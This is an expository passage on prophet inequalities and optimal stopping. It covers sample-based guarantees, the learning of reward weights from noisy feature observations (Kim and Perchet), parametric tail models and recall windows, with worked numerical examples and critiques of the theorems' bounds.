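One sample from each distribution gives the gambler no reliable information about rare, very large rewards. In *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples*, Cristi and Ziliotto prove that, for any ε > 0, on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples per distribution bring her within ε of the best ratio possible with full knowledge, whether the order is random or she chooses it. The number of samples needed per distribution does not grow with n.

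For i.i.d. rewards, the proofs imitate the known rule that reaches 0.745. For random order, nobody knows the best rule or even the best ratio, so the proofs have no optimal rule to imitate. An instance that Cristi and Ziliotto discuss shows both the difficulty and the way around it. One reward is always √3 - 1, about 0.732. Each of the other n-1 rewards is a·n with probability 1/n² and otherwise 0, so together they add about a to the prophet's average. If the gambler knows that a = 1, no rule earns her more than 73.2% of the prophet's average. If she doesn't know a, a few samples from each distribution almost certainly show only zeros for these n-1 rewards. The samples then don't reveal a, and she seems much worse off.

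In fact she loses nothing. Suppose she takes every jackpot and accepts the sure reward only if it arrives after a fraction x of the sequence. In a play without a jackpot, she gets the sure reward with probability 1 - x. In a play with one, she gets the jackpot if it comes before the sure reward, or if the sure reward came so early that she rejected it. For long sequences this has probability

1/2 + x - x²/2.

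At x = 2 - √3, about 0.268, both probabilities equal 0.732. She therefore earns 73.2% of the prophet's average whatever a is.

The general proof begins by showing that this holds in general. The gambler sets a cutoff for each distribution, so high that probably no reward will exceed its cutoff, and accepts any reward that does. She doesn't know how much average reward lies above each cutoff. If she did, she could achieve the best ratio, whatever the amounts were. A minimax theorem then provides a single randomized rule that does nearly as well for all possible amounts, as it did for the finite list of candidate distributions. She therefore needs the samples only to estimate the parts of the distributions below the cutoffs, to within a small relative error.

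That still leaves n different distributions to learn. Following earlier work by Liu and colleagues, Cristi and Ziliotto call a reward ε-small if it is nonzero with probability at most ε. They show that if most rewards are ε-small, the gambler can treat those as i.i.d. and lose only a fraction of order ε. With a constant number of samples from each distribution, she can sort the distributions so that all but O((1/ε)·ln(1/ε)) of them are small. She needs the samples' labels to do this. She then pools the samples from the small distributions, which gives her plenty of data about a single common distribution, and studies the others one by one.

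The minimax step proves only that a good rule exists, but Cristi and Ziliotto also show how to compute one in time polynomial in n by solving a linear program. The number of samples required is impractical, however. With full knowledge of the distributions, the best proven guarantee in random order is now 0.690, so beating the 0.635 guaranteed with a single sample would require ε below 0.055. At that value, the factor 1/ε⁵ is about two million samples per distribution, before the unstated constant, whereas the i.i.d. game needs only on the order of 1/ε samples per reward.

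### What full knowledge is worth in random order

The benchmark guarantee for known distributions in random order has risen from 1-1/e to 0.669 and then to 0.6724. *Prophet Secretary and Matching* (Chen, Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) raised it to 0.688. The upper bound has fallen from √3 - 1, which comes from the instance above with a = 1, to 0.7254 and then to 0.7235.

In October 2026, Feng and colleagues raised the lower bound to 0.6902 with a falling threshold like the one they use for i.i.d. rewards, which again depends only on the prophet's average E[M]. They also show that no such threshold curve, chosen in advance, can guarantee more than 0.6945 for long sequences. Their method doesn't give a gambler with a few samples the 0.6902 guarantee, because rare, very large rewards can make up most of E[M] without appearing in any sample.

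The best ratio with full knowledge is therefore between 0.6902 and 0.7235, and the best ratio with one sample per distribution is between 0.635 and 0.693. These ranges overlap slightly, so the bounds alone don't prove Cristi and Ziliotto's claim that one sample is not enough to match full knowledge in random order. The bounds do prove that one sample is not enough when the gambler chooses the order, because full knowledge then guarantees at least 0.725.

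## Can the gambler learn during the sequence and still earn 1-1/e?

A gambler without samples can learn from the rewards she rejects, but she can't guarantee more than 1/e of the prophet's average if the distribution can be anything. She can do better if each reward comes with visible information about its value. For example, an employer sees each candidate's test scores and years of experience before deciding. If the same few weights turn this information into value for every candidate, the employer can estimate the weights in a short exploration phase. Kim and Perchet (2026) prove in *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* that the gambler can then guarantee 1-1/e in long sequences, even if she sees the rewards only with random errors.

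### Rewards that depend on visible features

In their model, reward i comes with a list of d numbers, its feature vector x_i. The reward is

X_i = x_i·θ,

which means that each feature counts with a fixed weight and the results add up. The gambler doesn't know the weights θ. At position i she sees the features x_i exactly, but instead of the reward she sees y_i = X_i + η_i, where η_i is random noise with mean zero. Large errors are no more likely than for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If she accepts, she gets X_i and not y_i.

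The gambler has no samples of the rewards, but she knows the distribution of the features or can draw unlimited samples from it. For example, an employer may have thousands of old applications on file but no record of how well those applicants would have done the job. The features are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the rewards are i.i.d.

Three numbers describe how hard the weights are to learn. The squared length of every feature vector is at most L, and the squared length of θ is at most S, so no reward exceeds √(LS). The third number, λ, measures how well the features cover all directions. Each direction has an average squared component of x, taken over the distribution of features, and λ is the smallest of these averages. If λ is close to zero, some combination of features hardly ever occurs, so the gambler has little chance to learn its value. Since the averages over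 d perpendicular directions add up to at most L, λ can't exceed L/d.

### Explore-then-Decide

Kim and Perchet's main algorithm has two phases.

1. The gambler skips the first ℓ rewards and records their features and noisy values.
2. She estimates the weights by ridge regression. The estimate θ̂ minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors plus ρ times the squared length of θ̂, where ρ is a positive constant that keeps the estimate stable when she has little data.
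3. For any feature vector x, she computes a lower confidence bound, which is the predicted reward x·θ̂ minus a margin ξ(x).
4. She sets her threshold α so that the lower bound of a freshly drawn feature vector exceeds α with probability 1/n.
5. After the exploration phase, she accepts the first reward whose lower bound is at least α.

The margin depends on how much she has learned about rewards like the one in front of her. Let V be the d-by-d matrix Σ x_t x_tᵀ + ρI, summed over the skipped rewards. Then

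ξ(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x) · (σ·√(d·ln(n + nℓL/(dρ))) + √(Sρ)).

The first factor is small if many feature vectors from the exploration phase point in a similar direction to x. The second factor is large enough that, with probability at least 1-1/n, every prediction is within its margin of the true reward.

Suppose two candidates both have a predicted value of 0.9, but the margin is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second, who has an unusual background. Their lower bounds are 0.8 and 0.6, so the employer prefers the first. Equal margins would have no effect, because they would lower every prediction and the threshold by the same amount. Margins affect her choices only by making her less likely to accept rewards she knows less about.

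In step 5, the gambler decides whether to accept a reward from its features alone, ignoring its noisy value y_i. She uses noisy values only to estimate the weights.

### Why a bad estimate doesn't change how often she stops

A bad estimate θ̂ makes the gambler accept the wrong rewards, but it doesn't change how often she accepts one. With thresholds learned from samples, an estimation error did change how often she stopped, because it changed the threshold's level. Here, θ̂ and V stay fixed after the exploration phase, so the lower bound is a fixed function of the features. The remaining feature vectors are fresh draws from a distribution she knows, and she has chosen α so that a fresh draw passes with probability 1/n. She therefore accepts each reward she reaches with probability exactly 1/n, however wrong θ̂ is. If many feature vectors share the same lower bound, she needs a coin to break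 ties, as in the game with a known distribution.

She can stop at any of n-ℓ positions, so her stopping probability is

1 - (1 - 1/n)^(n-ℓ).

It remains to bound the value of an accepted reward. Let h be an upper limit on the margins. If every prediction is within its margin of the truth, then for every feature vector

X - 2h ≤ lower bound ≤ X.

The left inequality holds because the prediction may be too low by h, and the gambler subtracts up to h more. By the right inequality, an accepted reward is worth at least its lower bound. We can now apply the proof of 1-1/e to the lower bounds instead of the rewards. It shows that the mean accepted lower bound is at least the average of the largest of n fresh lower bounds, and this is at least E[M] - 2h. Apart from the unlikely case that the estimate is worse than its margins, the gambler earns at least

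(1 - (1 - 1/n)^(n-ℓ)) · (E[M] - 2h).

This argument is slightly shorter than Kim and Perchet's. They first show that α is at most 2h below the exact threshold of a gambler who knows θ, and then lose another 2h when they bound the surpluses, so their error term is 4h. The appendix gives h as

h = √(2L/(λℓ)) · (σ·√(d·ln(n + n²L/(dρ))) + √(Sρ)),

and the chance that this limit or one of the predictions fails is at most 1/n + d·e^(-λℓ/(8L)).

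Their Theorem 4.2 follows by letting n grow. If ℓ is a vanishing fraction of n, the stopping probability tends to 1-1/e. If ℓ also grows fast enough that h becomes small compared with E[M], the gambler's share of the prophet's average is at least 1-1/e in the limit. With d, L, S, σ and λ fixed and E[M] bounded away from zero, any power of n with an exponent between 0 and 1, such as ℓ = n^(2/3), satisfies both conditions. The distribution may also change with n. Kim and Perchet mention the case where L grows like √n, which Goldenshluger and Zeevi's results for a fixed distribution don't cover.

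### What the theorem guarantees for 100,000 rewards

For n = 100,000 and ℓ = n^(2/3), the gambler skips about 2,154 rewards, or 2.2% of the sequence. Skipping them lowers her stopping probability only slightly, from 0.632 to 0.624. She could restore it to 0.632 by accepting each remaining reward with probability 1/(n-ℓ), but her share of rare jackpots would then be only 0.618, because she would stop sooner and still miss the jackpots among the skipped rewards.

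The error term is a much bigger problem. With two features, L = S = σ = ρ = 1, and λ = 1/2 (its largest possible value), h is about 0.33 and 4h is about 1.32. No reward exceeds 1 in this case, so Kim and Perchet's lower bound on the gambler's average is negative and guarantees nothing. With the shorter argument, the error is 2h, or about 0.66, and the bound guarantees at most 21% of the prophet's average.

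The table shows how the guarantee grows with n for these values if E[M] is close to 1 and ℓ = n^(2/3).

| Rewards n | Skipped rewards ℓ | Stopping probability | Guarantee with error 4h | Guarantee with error 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,154 | 0.624 | none | 0.21 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.628 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 10 million | 46,416 | 0.630 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 100 million | 215,443 | 0.631 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
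| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.632 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

When n = 100,000, a longer exploration phase improves the guarantee, but not enough to make it attractive. With error 4h, the best choice is to skip about 30,000 rewards, which guarantees 0.32. The secretary rule would guarantee more without noise, 1/e (about 0.37). With error 2h, skipping about 18,000 rewards guarantees 0.43.

These figures reflect the proof's method more than the algorithm's performance. After 2,154 observations with σ = 1, the typical error in a predicted reward is only about 0.03, while the margin is about 0.22. The margin has to be this large because it covers all feature vectors at once with probability 1-1/n. The proof counts the full margin as a loss to the gambler, even though a margin that is the same for every reward doesn't affect her decisions.

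Suppose all feature vectors and θ have length 1, and the features cover the directions around θ evenly. The margins are then almost equal, and the gambler accepts a reward whose features point almost exactly along θ̂. The angle between θ̂ and θ is about 0.03 radians, so the reward is worth about 0.9995 instead of 1. The estimation error reduces her reward by about 0.05%, whereas the theorem allows for losing all of it.

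### Spreading exploration over the sequence

An advertiser or a recommendation service may not want to reject everything during the first part of the sequence. Kim and Perchet therefore also analyze an ε-greedy variant. At each position, the gambler explores with probability ε = √(ℓ/n), which means that she rejects the reward and adds its features and noisy value to her data. Otherwise she decides whether to accept the reward, using the lower bounds and threshold computed from her current data. The threshold changes as her estimate improves, but she still accepts with probability exactly 1/n whenever she decides.

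In long sequences this variant also guarantees 1-1/e, under nearly the same conditions, but it converges more slowly. For n = 100,000 and ℓ = 2,154, ε is about 0.147, so the gambler explores at about 14,700 positions instead of 2,154, and her stopping probability is 0.574. The proof uses a lower figure. It leaves out everything she accepts in the first √(nℓ) positions, also about 14,700, because she needs that many to collect about ℓ observations. After allowing for chance variation in the number of exploration steps, it uses 0.405 in place of 0.574, before subtracting anything for estimation errors.

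Most of this exploration is unnecessary. When the gambler rejects a reward in a decision step, she has seen the same features and noisy value as in an exploration step, but the ε-greedy rule leaves them out of her data. She could safely include them, because her decision depends only on the features and her earlier data. The rejection is therefore independent of the noise in y_i and doesn't bias the regression. If she skips ℓ rewards at the start and then keeps learning from every reward she rejects, she still accepts with probability 1/n at each position she reaches, so she stops as often as under Explore-then-Decide while her estimate keeps improving.

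### Simulations with two features

Kim and Perchet tested both algorithms on 100,000 rewards with two features, ℓ = n^(2/3), ρ = 1 and normal noise of varying size. They drew the coordinates of θ and the feature vectors uniformly and then normalized them. For comparison, they applied the secretary rule to the noisy values. Both algorithms earned more than 1-1/e of the prophet's average and more than the secretary rule, and their lead grew with the noise.

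The two learning algorithms' lead over the secretary rule grows because the rule selects mostly for noise. If σ = 1 and no reward exceeds 1, the largest noise term among the 36,788 rewards the rule skips is typically about 4.2. A later reward needs extreme noise to beat the values already seen, and its true value matters much less. The learning algorithms use noisy values only in a regression, where most of the noise averages out.

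The ε-greedy gambler's earnings above 1-1/e are harder to explain. The features are bounded, and among 100,000 draws in two dimensions the best reward is within 1% of the largest possible one. Her average reward can therefore be at most about 1% higher than her stopping probability times the prophet's average. With the exact threshold, she stops with probability 0.574, so she should earn at most about 0.58 of the prophet's average. Explore-then-Decide should earn just under 0.63, which is close enough to 1-1/e for simulation error to explain the difference.

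The simulated ε-greedy gambler must have stopped more often than the theorem assumes, or received something when she didn't stop. One possible cause is error in her threshold, which she estimates from a finite number of simulated feature vectors. A 1-1/n quantile is hard to estimate unless that number is much larger than n. A threshold set too low would help her here, since many rewards are nearly as good as the best one. The simulations support using features when the rewards are noisy, but they don't test the constant 1-1/e, because a distribution with many nearly equal top rewards is not a hard case for a gambler who stops too easily.

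### Noise without features

Kim and Perchet also consider a gambler who sees noisy rewards and has no features. In their Proposition 4.1, each reward is 1 with probability c/n, for some fixed c, and 0 otherwise, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. For any σ > 0, her share of the prophet's average reward tends to 0 as n grows, even if she knows the distribution.

To prove this, they let her see all n noisy values before choosing. The best she can do is to choose the reward that is most likely to be a 1. By Bayes' rule, a reward with noisy value y is a 1 with probability at most

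(c/n)/(1 - c/n) · e^((2y-1)/(2σ²)).

The largest noisy value almost never exceeds 1 + σ·√(8·ln n). At that value, the exponential factor grows more slowly than any power of n, so after dividing by n, the probability that even this reward is a 1 still tends to 0. With c = σ = 1 and n = 100,000, a gambler who picks the largest noisy value receives a reward of 1 in about one of every 2,000 plays, while the prophet does so in 63% of plays.

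When σ is small, the collapse happens only in very long sequences, because a 1 is easy to recognize as long as it exceeds the largest noise among the zeros. The largest noise typically reaches 1 at about 3.5 million rewards for σ = 0.2 and at about 10^23 for σ = 0.1.

Noise does less damage if the distribution has a longer tail. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) study someone who sees all n noisy values at once and then chooses one reward. In one example, the rewards are distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and every value has noise with standard deviation σ. For large n, the best choice earns about 1/√(1+σ²) of the prophet's average, or 71% for σ = 1 and 10% for σ = 10. The share doesn't vanish as n grows, because the largest rewards grow at the same rate as the largest noise terms. In the example with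 zeros and ones, the largest reward stays at 1 while the largest noise terms keep growing.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove for this distribution that if all but a few of the values are noisy enough, no way of choosing gets a constant share of the prophet's average, even with full knowledge of the distribution. The constants in the proof are so large that the bound is informative only when ln n exceeds about six billion, but the formula 1/√(1+σ²) shows the same effect for sequences of ordinary length. They also prove that if a constant fraction of the values have little noise, and the chooser knows which values are noisier than others, she can get a constant share without knowing the distribution. She picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the values, starting with the least noisy, and takes the largest of those.

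One can also weaken the prophet. Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn showed in 1998 that the classical guarantees still hold with noisy observations if the prophet, like the gambler, sees only the noisy values, though all at once. Kim and Perchet keep a prophet who knows the true rewards, so they must rule out the example with zeros and ones another way.

### What rules out the collapse

Kim and Perchet's explanation is that the prophet's average must not be too small. In their corollary, they set

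ℓ = (L(σ²d + S)/λ) · f(n) · ln(Ln),

where f is a slowly growing function, and require ℓ to be a vanishing fraction of n and E[M] to be large compared with 1/√f(n). They describe the condition on E[M] as mild, because it holds whenever E[M] stays above some positive constant.

The condition on E[M] can't prevent the collapse. In the example with zeros and ones, the prophet's average tends to 1 - e^(-c), a positive constant (0.632 for c = 1). The example satisfies the condition, but the gambler still gets nothing in the limit.

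The features explain the difference in two ways. They let her judge a reward without relying on its own noisy value, which is her only evidence about it in the example. And because the same weights apply to every reward, she can average the noise over the whole exploration phase, so her error shrinks like 1/√ℓ. A gambler without features gets one noisy observation of each reward, and exploring longer doesn't make that observation more precise.

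We can check this by adding one feature to the example, with weight 1, that equals 1 when the reward is 1 and 0 otherwise. The gambler can then match the prophet without an exploration phase by taking the first reward whose feature is 1.

Yet Kim and Perchet's theorem doesn't cover this easy case. The feature is almost always 0, so λ is c/n, which makes the required ℓ larger than n. Choosing other feature vectors that produce the same rewards doesn't bring the case under the theorem. A reward of 1 requires the squared length of θ to be at least 1/L, so the average squared component of x along θ is at most cL/n. Therefore λ is at most cL/n, and the required ℓ can't be a vanishing fraction of the sequence.

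With more features, this requirement rules out cases that really are hard. Suppose there are ten rare kinds of reward, each appearing with probability 1/n, and one kind is worth 1 while every other reward is worth 0. A short exploration phase will probably contain none of the rare kinds, so the gambler learns nothing about which one is valuable. If the noise is large, she learns little more from a single noisy look at each. She can recognize a rare reward when it appears, but she picks the right kind in not much more than one play in ten, compared with 63% for the prophet. Exact features are useful to her only if she can learn what they are worth, and λ measures whether a few rewards are enough to learn this.

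This also limits the practical use of the result. An employer can learn how to weigh the qualities of a rare, outstanding candidate from ordinary candidates only if those qualities vary among the ordinary ones. If the best candidates are valuable because of a feature that almost nobody else has, the exploration phase must be long enough to include several people who have it.

### Why the limit of 1/e does not apply

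Correa and colleagues proved that, without features, the gambler can guarantee no more than 1/e even if she knows a finite list of candidate distributions and the probability of each. A gambler in the linear model also has partial knowledge, since she knows the distribution up to d unknown weights. It may seem strange that this helps so much when a finite list doesn't help at all.

The list fails because the size of a new best reward doesn't tell her whether it is the jackpot. Now suppose each reward arrives with a feature vector that lists what it would be worth under each candidate distribution. For the merchant with good and bad days, every customer would come with two numbers, her valuation on a good day and on a bad day. The reward is one of the two, so the weights on them are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the merchant sees rewards without noise, he learns what kind of day it is from the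 first customer whose two numbers differ. From then on he knows the distribution and can guarantee at least 1-1/e.

Both versions have the same list of distributions with the same probabilities. They differ only in the features, which let the gambler identify from an ordinary reward the distribution from which the jackpots will come. In the linear model, too, she can work out what a feature vector is worth before she has seen it, by combining what she has learned from other vectors. The proof of the 1/e limit does not apply to her because she judges a reward by its features, which have a known distribution, rather than by how it compares with earlier rewards.

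### From 1-1/e to the best possible ratio

In the linear model, the gambler need not accept with the same probability at every position. After she finishes exploring, the lower confidence bounds of the remaining rewards are i.i.d. draws from a distribution she can compute. She can raise negative bounds to zero and treat the resulting values as the rewards in a game with a known distribution.

If she plays the 0.745 schedule in that game, she earns at least 0.745 times the average of the largest bound, which is at most 2h below the largest remaining reward. She has skipped only a vanishing fraction of the sequence, so her ratio tends to at least 0.745 whenever h becomes small compared with E[M], the same condition as for 1-1/e. If she plays by backward induction, she comes within 2h of what the best policy with known weights would earn on the remaining rewards, which may be well above 0.745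 times the prophet's average.

A follow-up paper reaches the best policy's ratio in a different model, without features or noise. Kim, Grebennikova and Perchet (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities*, assume that the gambler knows the shape of the distribution up to one unknown number θ:

P(X > x) = e^(-θ·φ(x)),

where φ is a known increasing function. With φ(x) = x the rewards are exponential, and with φ(x) = ln(x/x_0) they follow a Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail. Uniform rewards between two known limits also fit this form.

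Whatever φ is, the transformed rewards φ(X) are exponential with mean 1/θ. The gambler skips m rewards, averages their transformed values to estimate θ, and raises the estimate slightly. She then finds her thresholds by backward induction, as if the raised estimate were exact. A higher θ makes large rewards less likely, so the raised estimate is pessimistic and her thresholds are somewhat too low.

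The exploration phase can be very short. Its length must be a vanishing fraction of n. It must also grow faster than (ln n)², because small errors in θ have a large effect far out in the tail. If the estimate is 1% too high, a threshold meant for level 1 has a level of about n^0.01, which is 1.12 for 100,000 rewards. The relative error in θ must therefore be small compared with 1/ln n. Averaging m rewards gives a relative error of about 1/√m, so m must be large compared with (ln n)².

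In the limit, the gambler's share of the prophet's average comes as close as she likes to the best share possible with θ known. For exponential and uniform rewards, that share tends to 1, and the proven rate of convergence is slightly better than for the rule of Goldenshluger and Zeevi. The bigger difference is for Pareto rewards. With γ = 1/θ, the best share tends to

(1-γ)^(-γ) / Γ(1-γ),

where Γ is the gamma function. This is about 0.845 for θ = 3 and 0.798 for θ = 2. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule based only on comparisons can reach it.

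In simulations on exponential, Pareto and bounded rewards, their algorithm approached the best possible share in each case and did better than the comparison-based rules, especially on the Pareto rewards. All of this depends on her having the right φ. If she assumes an exponential tail and the true distribution also contains very large rewards too rare to appear in a short exploration phase, her estimate of θ can look good without reflecting those rewards at all. Kim and colleagues leave open how much she loses when the assumed shape is wrong.

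## What does exploration cost when the rewards have different distributions?

With i.i.d. rewards, the gambler loses almost nothing by exploring briefly, because the largest reward is equally likely to be at any position. If she skips 965 of 30,000 rewards, the best remaining reward still averages at least 96.8% of the best overall. This is why Kim and colleagues could match the best policy's share in the limit after skipping a vanishing fraction of the sequence.

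When the rewards have different distributions, the best ones may all come first. An employer who rejects the first 965 applicants to learn about the distributions may reject all the strong candidates. If she already knew the distributions, she wouldn't need to reject anyone just to learn. Kim and Perchet study this problem in their linear model. Each reward is still a weighted sum of d visible features, with the same unknown weights θ, but each position now has its own feature distribution, which the gambler knows.

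### Growing rewards that stop without warning

Their Proposition 5.2 shows that no rule can guarantee more than the smaller of 1/2 and 1/d of the prophet's average, even without noise. The 1/2 comes from the familiar instance with a sure reward followed by a rare, large one, which needs only one feature, and the 1/d comes from an instance in which each feature appears only once.

In that instance, for i up to d, the i-th feature vector has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so the i-th reward equals the i-th weight. All later feature vectors and rewards are zero. The weights are 1, K, K² and so on, for some large K, up to a position the gambler doesn't know, and 0 after that.

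Let p_i be the probability that she stops at reward i if the rewards have kept growing up to that point. This probability can't depend on later weights, because she hasn't seen any evidence about them. The probabilities p_1, ..., p_d add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/d. An adversary who knows her rule ends the growth at that position. She then gets the largest reward with probability at most 1/d, and anything else she gets is worth at most 1/K as much. Her share of the prophet's reward is therefore at most

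1/d + 1/K.

With four features and K = 100, this is 0.26. She can guarantee 1/d on this instance by choosing one of the first d positions at random before play, so the bound is tight here.

Kim and Perchet's proof shows that for every rule, there are weights on which it does badly, which is enough to establish a limit on the competitive ratio. They word the proposition as if every rule does badly on the same weights, but that can't be right, because for any fixed weights there is a rule that stops at the best position.

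The features don't help the gambler because she learns nothing about the next weight from seeing one. If d = n, every reward has its own weight and the linear model imposes no restriction. She then faces arbitrary values in the worst possible order. *Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order* (2015) notes that no non-trivial guarantee exists in this case. The guarantee also vanishes if d grows much more slowly than n, for example like ln n.

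### Half of what is left

Kim and Perchet's first response is to weaken the prophet. In Theorem 5.1, he may choose only among the rewards that come after the exploration phase. Call his average R. The gambler skips ℓ rewards, estimates the weights by ridge regression as before, and sets the threshold

α = (1/2) · E[largest predicted reward among positions ℓ+1 to n].

She can calculate this average by drawing feature vectors for the remaining positions from their known distributions and applying her estimated weights. She then accepts the first reward whose lower confidence bound is at least α.

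In the i.i.d. game she chose a threshold that each lower bound exceeds with probability 1/n. That rule doesn't suit different distributions, since a single position may account for most of the prophet's average. When the distributions are known, a threshold of R/2, where R is the expected maximum, guarantees her half the prophet's average. Small errors in this threshold do little harm. If she uses a threshold t and stops with probability p, the classical lower bound on her expected reward is p·t + (1-p)·(R - t), so missing R/2 by a dollar lowers her guarantee by at most a dollar.

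If every prediction is within h of the true reward, α is within h/2 of R/2. Each lower bound is at most 2h below the true reward. Together these errors cost the gambler at most 5h/2, so apart from the unlikely case that the estimate fails, she earns at least

R/2 - 5h/2.

Her share of R therefore tends to at least 1/2 if the exploration phase is a vanishing fraction of the sequence but long enough to make h small compared with R.

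She could reduce the loss from 5h/2 to h by setting α to half the expected maximum of the lower bounds instead of half the expected maximum of the predictions. After exploration, the lower bounds are independent and she knows their distributions, so the classical theorem applies to them once negative bounds are raised to zero. Their expected maximum is at least R - 2h, and the theorem guarantees half of that, which is at least R/2 - h.

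As in the i.i.d. case, h is large for sequences of realistic length. With two features, ℓ = n^(2/3) and the same constants as before (L = S = σ = ρ = 1 and a smallest average squared component of 1/2), h is about 0.43 for 30,000 rewards. The theorem guarantees nothing at that length, because no reward exceeds 1. For ten million rewards, h is about 0.08, and the theorem guarantees the gambler about 0.31 if R is close to 1.

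### How much does the weaker prophet give up?

A guarantee of half of R is weak if R is small. In the instance with growing rewards, every reward after position d is 0, so the weaker prophet gets nothing after an exploration phase of at least d rewards. The theorem's condition on λ' excludes this instance. λ' is the smallest average squared component of the feature vector over all directions and positions. With two or more features, a fixed feature vector has no component in directions perpendicular to it, so λ' = 0.

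The same condition limits how much the weaker prophet can lose. No reward can exceed B = √L·‖θ‖, where L is the largest squared length of a feature vector and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. At every position, including the late ones, the average of X² is at least λ'·‖θ‖², which equals (λ'/L)·B². A reward with this mean square must have some chance of exceeding any amount below √(λ'/L)·B. Over a long sequence, at least one of the later rewards almost certainly does. In the limit, the weaker prophet therefore keeps at least a fraction

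√(λ'/L)

of the full prophet's average, and the gambler is guaranteed half of that fraction.

An example with two features and θ = (1, 0) shows that the loss can be this large. During exploration, the feature vector is (1, 0) half the time, which gives a reward of 1, and otherwise (0, 1) or (0, -1) with equal probability, which both give 0. Later vectors are (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, -0.71) with equal probability, and both give 0.71. All vectors have length 1, and λ' is 1/2, its largest possible value. The full prophet gets almost exactly 1, and the weaker prophet gets 0.71.

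The table gives the limits for long sequences when the features cover all directions evenly, so that λ' = L/d.

| Features d | Limit of 1/d from Proposition 5.2 | Least share kept by the weaker prophet | Gambler's guarantee against the full prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

With more than four features, the guarantee is higher than 1/d. Proposition 5.2 therefore doesn't cover the case where every position has well-spread features, and doesn't show that the weaker benchmark is necessary there. The best possible ratio against the full prophet in that case is still unknown.

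A positive λ' isn't enough to protect the gambler if it is tiny compared with L. If each vector in the instance with growing rewards also contained the other features, in amounts so small that the noise hid their effect, she would still get no more than about 1/d.

### One chance to go back

In the instance with growing rewards, the gambler loses because she can't return to a reward she has skipped. If she could, she would lose nothing, since after d positions she has seen every reward that is worth anything and could take the largest.

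In many real situations, a decision-maker can return to an earlier option. Marshall, Miranda and Zuo (2020), in *Windowed Prophet Inequalities*, point out that a buyer may leave a bid open for some time before buying elsewhere. Benomar and colleagues mention a diner who walks back to a restaurant and a homeowner who returns to an earlier offer, though the buyer may by then offer less or have lost interest. Employers often interview several candidates before deciding.

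Kim and Perchet model this as window access. With a window of length w, the gambler at position i may accept any of the latest w rewards, including the current one. Their algorithm uses the window only once:

1. The gambler skips the first ℓ rewards, recording their features and noisy values, and estimates the weights.
2. She sets α to half the expected largest predicted reward in the whole sequence. For the skipped rewards she uses the features she saw, and for the others she averages over fresh draws.
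3. At position ℓ+1, she computes the lower confidence bounds of all ℓ+1 rewards so far. If the highest is at least α, she accepts that reward.
4. Otherwise she gives up the earlier rewards for good and accepts the first later one whose lower bound is at least α.

Suppose the largest predicted reward averages 1.0, so α = 0.5. The employer immediately hires the early candidate with the highest lower bound if that bound is 0.6, but moves on if it is 0.4.

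This rule guarantees 1/2 against the full prophet in long sequences (Theorem 5.4). The proof treats the first ℓ+1 rewards as a single reward, equal to the largest of them. The game then consists of n-ℓ independent rewards, none of which the gambler has to skip, and the usual argument for 1/2 applies up to estimation errors. The gambler judges the early rewards with weights learned from those same rewards, but this doesn't invalidate the argument because the confidence bounds hold for all feature vectors at once.

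The window must be at least ℓ+1 long. If the number of features and the other constants are fixed, ℓ need only grow slightly faster than ln n, so the window can be a vanishing fraction of the sequence. But the early rewards must remain available at full value for that long. If each is still available with probability q, regardless of its value, the largest reward of the sequence is available with probability at least q, and the guarantee falls to q/2.

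### Why a longer window doesn't beat 1/2

Proposition 5.3 shows that a gambler who can look back over a window of up to n-1 rewards still cannot do better than 1/2. It uses an instance from Marshall and colleagues, which modifies the familiar example of a sure reward followed by a rare jackpot by placing n-2 zeros between them. With a window of n-1, the gambler can keep the sure reward available until position n-1, but she must still take it or lose it before she sees the last reward.

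This instance has λ' = 0, so it doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 5.4. With a single feature, however, replacing the zeros with tiny constant rewards makes λ' positive and barely affects either player, so the limit of 1/2 also holds under the theorem's conditions. Recall makes up for what the gambler loses by having to learn the distributions, but it doesn't raise her guarantee above what she could achieve if she knew them.

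### Earlier samples instead of a window

If the gambler has suitable data before play, she needs neither a window nor an exploration phase. In Remark 5.5, Kim and Perchet give her ℓ samples, each consisting of a feature vector and a noisy reward drawn at one of the n positions. She estimates the weights from these samples, sets α to half the expected largest predicted reward over all n positions, and can accept a reward from the start. This again guarantees 1/2 in long sequences.

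The number of samples can be polylogarithmic in n, for example on the order of (ln n)². For 30,000 rewards, the formula with two features and the constants above gives about 640 samples. The rule that takes the largest sample as a threshold needs one sample from each distribution, or 30,000 in all. It assumes no connection between the distributions, so a record of one kind of customer doesn't help judge another. In the linear model, every sample gives information about the same d weights, and the samples may come from any ℓ positions.

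This comparison slightly overstates the linear model's advantage. The 1/2 guarantee with one sample per distribution holds exactly for every n and doesn't require the gambler to know anything about features. With 640 samples and 30,000 rewards, the error terms in Kim and Perchet's proof are still larger than the guarantee.

### Simulations with 30,000 rewards

Kim and Perchet tested the rules with and without a window on 30,000 rewards with two features and ℓ = n^(2/3), or about 965. For each position, they drew a random range for each feature and then drew the feature uniformly from that range. Both rules earned more than half of the full prophet's average, although the theorem for the rule without a window covers only the weaker prophet. The rule with the window earned more, and both beat the secretary rule by a margin that grew with the noise.

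These simulations don't test the danger that Proposition 5.2 describes. Because the ranges are random, no part of the sequence is systematically better than another. The first 965 positions contain the largest reward in only about 3% of cases, much as they would with i.i.d. rewards, so skipping them reduces the reward only slightly.

The window probably helps here for a different reason. It lets the gambler compare 966 rewards at once and take the one with the highest lower bound. Without it, she accepts the first reward whose lower bound reaches half the expected maximum, and that reward may be only a little better than this threshold. Measuring how much recall helps as a remedy for exploration would require putting the best distributions in the first 965 positions, where the gambler without a window would miss them all.

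## What changes when the same game is played many times?

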